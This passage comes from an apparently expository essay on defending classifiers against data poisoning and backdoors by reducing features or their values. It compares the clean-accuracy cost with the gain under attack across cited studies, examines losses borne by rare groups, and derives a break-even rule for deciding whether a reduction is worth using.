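where Φ(t) is the share of a bell curve below t standard deviations. With all their features, both tasks have the same error, but they respond very differently to feature reduction:

| Features kept | Error on the simple task (%) | Error on the complex task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
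| 50 | 2.3 | 7.9 |
| 25 | 2.3 | 15.9 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 26.4 |

(This assumes that the defender keeps the strong feature in the simple task.)

Value reduction has a similar effect. Suppose the defender records only whether each feature is above or below the midpoint between the class averages. Accuracy on the simple task doesn't change, because the best classifier depends only on which side of the midpoint its one useful feature is on. In the complex task, the error rises from 2.3% to about 5.4%, because a value far from the midpoint now counts no more than one right next to it.

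Complex tasks also depend on combinations of features. A card payment may be suspicious when the shop and the customer's phone are in different countries, even if neither country is suspicious on its own. A method that scores features one at a time could drop both features and lose this signal.

### What the measurements show

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) ran an early test of value reduction on images of different complexity. They were studying evasion, so they altered the images only at test time and did not retrain the networks. They reduced the number of bits per colour value, and also tried median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. The table gives accuracy on unattacked images, with dashes for settings they left out of this comparison.

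| Task | Original (%) | 5 bits (%) | 4 bits (%) | 1 bit (%) | Smoothing, 2 × 2 window (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.43 | – | – | 99.33 | 99.28 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 94.84 | 94.55 | 93.11 | – | 89.29 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 69.70 | 69.40 | 68.00 | – | 65.40 |

Accuracy on the handwritten digits falls by only 0.1 points when every pixel becomes pure black or white. Accuracy on the photographs falls by 1.7 points at four bits, which still allows 16 levels for each colour. This supports the idea that complex tasks lose more accuracy, although handwritten digits are almost black and white to begin with.

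The two sets of photographs don't show that having more classes leads to a greater loss of accuracy. Four-bit colour lowers accuracy by the same amount on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, as on CIFAR-10, which has ten, and smoothing lowers it slightly less on ImageNet. ImageNet's photographs are larger and probably contain more repeated information, so losing some of it matters less. The differences are also small compared with the uncertainty, since Xu and colleagues give a different figure for the original ImageNet accuracy, 68.36%, in another table.

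CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 make a better comparison because they have the same image size and the same number of training images. In the compression results, JPEG and greyscale each reduced accuracy more than twice as much with 100 classes as with ten. The extra classes may not be the only cause, because each class in CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images.

The loss also depends on which information the task needs. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed colour, texture or shape from test images and measured how much accuracy different networks kept. They tested 12 networks on 800 photographs from 16 broad categories, such as aeroplanes and knives. Without colour, a standard ResNet-50 kept 92% of its original accuracy, a loss of about 7 percentage points. MobileNetV3, a small network for phones, lost about 12 points, while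 a network trained on images with captions (CLIP) lost less than 2 and people lost almost nothing.

A ResNet-50 had classified most of these photographs with high confidence, so the accuracy loss might be larger on harder images. Retraining on grey images might reduce the loss. The loss also varied widely between networks on the same photographs, so a defender should measure it on the network they will use.

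Burgert and colleagues also trained networks on medical and satellite images. Removing colour substantially lowered accuracy on most of the medical datasets, which include stained tissue, blood cells and skin lesions. It didn't affect accuracy on chest X-rays, which are already grey. Networks trained on satellite images relied heavily on texture, the fine repeated detail that smoothing removes. Converting images to greyscale therefore loses little accuracy on everyday photographs, but it is a poor choice for diagnosing skin disease.

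Earlier work concluded that networks depend mostly on local shape in everyday photographs. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) adjusted for how much each alteration obscured the differences between categories, and found instead that networks lost more accuracy from blurred texture than from distorted shape. If that is right, reductions that remove fine detail may reduce accuracy more than the earlier results suggest.

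### Costs and gains compared

The next table lists the accuracy lost and the gains from studies described earlier. For the filters, the attacker added the stated amount of poison. For the other image datasets, the attacker altered every training image, and the gain is an average over several poisons unless the table lists only one.

| Task | Reduction | Study | Clean cost, L (points) | Gain under attack, G (points) |
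|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron spam, 3% poison | Sphere and slab filters | Suya and colleagues | 0.3 | 6.0 |
| Dogfish, 3% poison | Sphere and slab filters | Suya and colleagues | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| MNIST 1–7, 10% poison | Sphere and slab filters | Suya and colleagues | 1.2 | 5.5 |
| Malicious PDFs | Keyword counts capped at 20 | Xiao and colleagues | None, according to the study | Not measured |
| CIFAR-10 | Greyscale | Liu and colleagues | 2.3 | 31.1 |
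| CIFAR-10 | Two bits per value | Liu and colleagues | 6.0 | 25.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | JPEG, quality 10 | Liu and colleagues | 9.3 | 50.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | JPEG, quality 10 | Liu and colleagues | 19.7 | 41.1 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | JPEG, quality 10 | Liu and colleagues | 3.8 | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Orthogonal projection | Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | 4.2 | 43.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Orthogonal projection | Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | 47.3 | 49.9 (one poison) |
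| CIFAR-10 | Frozen ImageNet features | Lu and colleagues | 2.1 | 19.1 (one poison) |

A larger gain doesn't necessarily mean a better defence, because gains depend on the attack. Altering every image does far more damage than adding 3% poison, so a defence has much more accuracy to recover. The averages also hide failures, as greyscale's effect ranges from a gain of 77 points against one poison to a loss of 10 against another.

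The accuracy lost on clean data is easier to compare. It ranges from almost nothing to 47 points, and several ways of limiting features or their values reduce accuracy much less than private training from scratch, which lowered it by about 16 points in Hong and colleagues' experiments.

### Who bears the loss

Dropping rare words can cause a large loss of accuracy in a small group that overall accuracy hides, as in the earlier example of fraudulent transactions. Suppose 2% of an organisation's legitimate mail is in Welsh, and the defender keeps only words that appear in at least 3% of messages. This removes every word found only in Welsh mail. If accuracy on Welsh mail falls from 97% to 50%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.9 points.

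Outlier filters can have the same effect, because members of a rare group tend to be far from the average. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with EPIc, a defence that repeatedly removes training examples whose gradients differ from the rest. EPIc deletes whole examples instead of features or values, but the risk to rare groups is similar.

They used two image tasks. The first was to distinguish water birds from land birds, where only about 1% of the training images showed water birds on land. The second was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where blond men made up 0.9% of the training set. They compared the ordinary defence with a version that could not delete examples of the rare groups. The table gives the accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy, with the standard deviation over three runs.

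| Task and attack | Worst group, rare examples protected (%) | Worst group, ordinary defence (%) | Overall, rare examples protected (%) | Overall, ordinary defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, backdoor | 59.0 ± 2.5 | 55.8 ± 6.0 | 95.5 | 95.0 |
| Birds, attack on one group | 59.1 ± 3.0 | 55.3 ± 3.2 | 94.6 | 94.2 |
| Birds, gradient matching | 50.2 ± 2.0 | 43.5 ± 7.8 | 95.8 | 94.6 |
| CelebA, backdoor | 54.8 ± 3.2 | 40.5 ± 4.5 | 93.9 | 94.0 |

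The worst group always loses between 3.2 and 14.3 points of accuracy. With only three runs, the differences on birds could be due to chance. The loss on CelebA is much clearer, but it does not show up in overall accuracy.

Methods meant to help rare groups can make poisoning more effective. One of them, Just Train Twice, trains a model, then trains again with more weight on the examples the first model got wrong. On CelebA, this gave extra weight to 97% of the blond men but also to 99.9% of the poisoned images. The backdoor then worked 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers kept the poisoned images from getting extra weight.

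Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, poison made by flipping the labels in the easiest group is very likely to be harder to learn than any genuine group. A method that gives more weight to difficult examples will therefore favour this poison. A defence that removes the most difficult examples would remove this poison first, but it would need a rule for when to stop.

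Combining a defence with a method for helping rare groups did not solve the problem. One suggested remedy is a trusted sample with enough examples from each group, though such samples are hard to collect. A defender who has one should measure all four accuracies separately for each important group. If a reduction harms one group, restoring a few of the features that group depends on may weaken protection less than abandoning the reduction.

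### A break-even rule

Let p be the chance that someone poisons a given training run. Write A for the full model's accuracy after clean training and B for its accuracy under attack. The expected accuracies are then

full model: (1 − p) × A + p × B

reduced model: (1 − p) × (A − L) + p × (B + G)

The reduced model has the higher expected accuracy if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which is the same as

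p > L / (L + G)

For the Enron filters, L is 0.3 and G is 6.0, so the break-even chance is 0.3 / 6.3, or about 5%. With weekly retraining, the filters are worth using if an attacker poisons at least three of the 52 training runs in a year. Even with them, an attack would raise the spam filter's error to 28.8%, so it still wouldn't be safe.

A small error in L can change the break-even chance of an attack considerably. If the true loss were 0.1 points, the break-even chance would be 1.6%, and if it were 0.8, it would be 12%. The expected size of the attack also matters. On MNIST 1–7, the same filters break even at an 18% chance of attack if the attacker adds 10% poison. With only 3% poison, the filters save at most as much accuracy under attack as they lose without one, so they are worth using only if an attack is more likely than not.

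For scraped images, p is the chance that someone has altered essentially the whole dataset. Based on the averages in the table, greyscale is worth using on CIFAR-10 if p is above about 7%, and JPEG is worth using if p is above 16% on CIFAR-10 or 32% on CIFAR-100. If G is negative, as it was for JPEG when only some of the images were poisoned, the reduction isn't worth using however likely an attack is.

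The rule weights all errors equally. If losing a legitimate email costs ten times as much as letting spam through, the defender should measure L and G in money instead of percentage points.

### Backdoors and single costly errors

The break-even rule doesn't work for backdoors or targeted attacks. These attacks barely change overall accuracy, so G is close to zero, and applying the rule would mean rejecting almost any defence that lowers clean accuracy.

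In these cases, the defender should compare the cost of the extra everyday errors with the expected harm from a successful attack. Suppose a face-recognition system at an office entrance makes 100,000 decisions a year. A reduction lowers its accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, which causes 300 extra errors a year at 2 euros each, or 600 euros. It also lowers a backdoor's chance of working from 90% to 20%. If a break-in would cost 1 million euros, the reduction saves an average of 700,000 euros per attack. It is worth using if the chance of an attack in a year is above 600 / 700,000, or about 1 in 1,200.

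This calculation assumes that the attacker tries only once. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten attempts works is 89%. The defender then has to reduce the success rate much further, or limit the number of attempts.

Some errors are so harmful that no reduction in everyday errors could justify them. For those, it makes more sense to set a maximum acceptable success rate for attacks first, and then choose the most accurate model that stays below it against the strongest attack available. If no model does, the defender needs another safeguard, such as having a person check the decision.

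### How attackers respond

The chance of attack is hard to estimate, partly because having seen no attacks is weak evidence that future ones are unlikely. Attackers may have ignored a system because it wasn't yet valuable, or may have poisoned it without anyone noticing. Repeated attempts to skew Gmail's filter suggest that attacks on a large email service may be close to certain.

The defence can also change the chance of attack. Let p₀ be the chance without the reduction and p₁ the chance with it. The reduction raises expected accuracy if

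p₀ × damage to the full model > L + p₁ × damage to the reduced model

where damage is the accuracy that each model loses to an attack. On Enron, the damage is 31.9 points without the filters and 25.6 with them. If p₀ and p₁ are equal, this gives the same 5% as before.

If the filters discourage half of the attackers because an attack now achieves less, they become worth using once p₀ reaches only 1.6%. But attackers might instead try more often to make up for the weaker effect. If they attack 25% more often, the expected damage is 32.0 × p₀ with the filters and 31.9 × p₀ without them, so the filters would not be worth using however common attacks were.

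Attackers might also redesign the poison to fit the new limits, which lowers G, or stop poisoning and try to evade the model, which now uses fewer features. If a defence does discourage attacks, the defender may see none for a year, conclude that the risk was low and remove the defence.

Calculating the break-even chance of attack is more useful than guessing the exact chance. If the break-even chance is 5% and the plausible range is 20% to 60%, the reduction is clearly worth it even though the estimate is poor. If the range is 1% to 20%, the defender can look for a reduction that loses less accuracy, or keep using the full model and have a tested reduced one ready. Switching models after an attack works only if someone detects the attack in time, so keeping a reduced model in reserve is a poor plan against backdoors.
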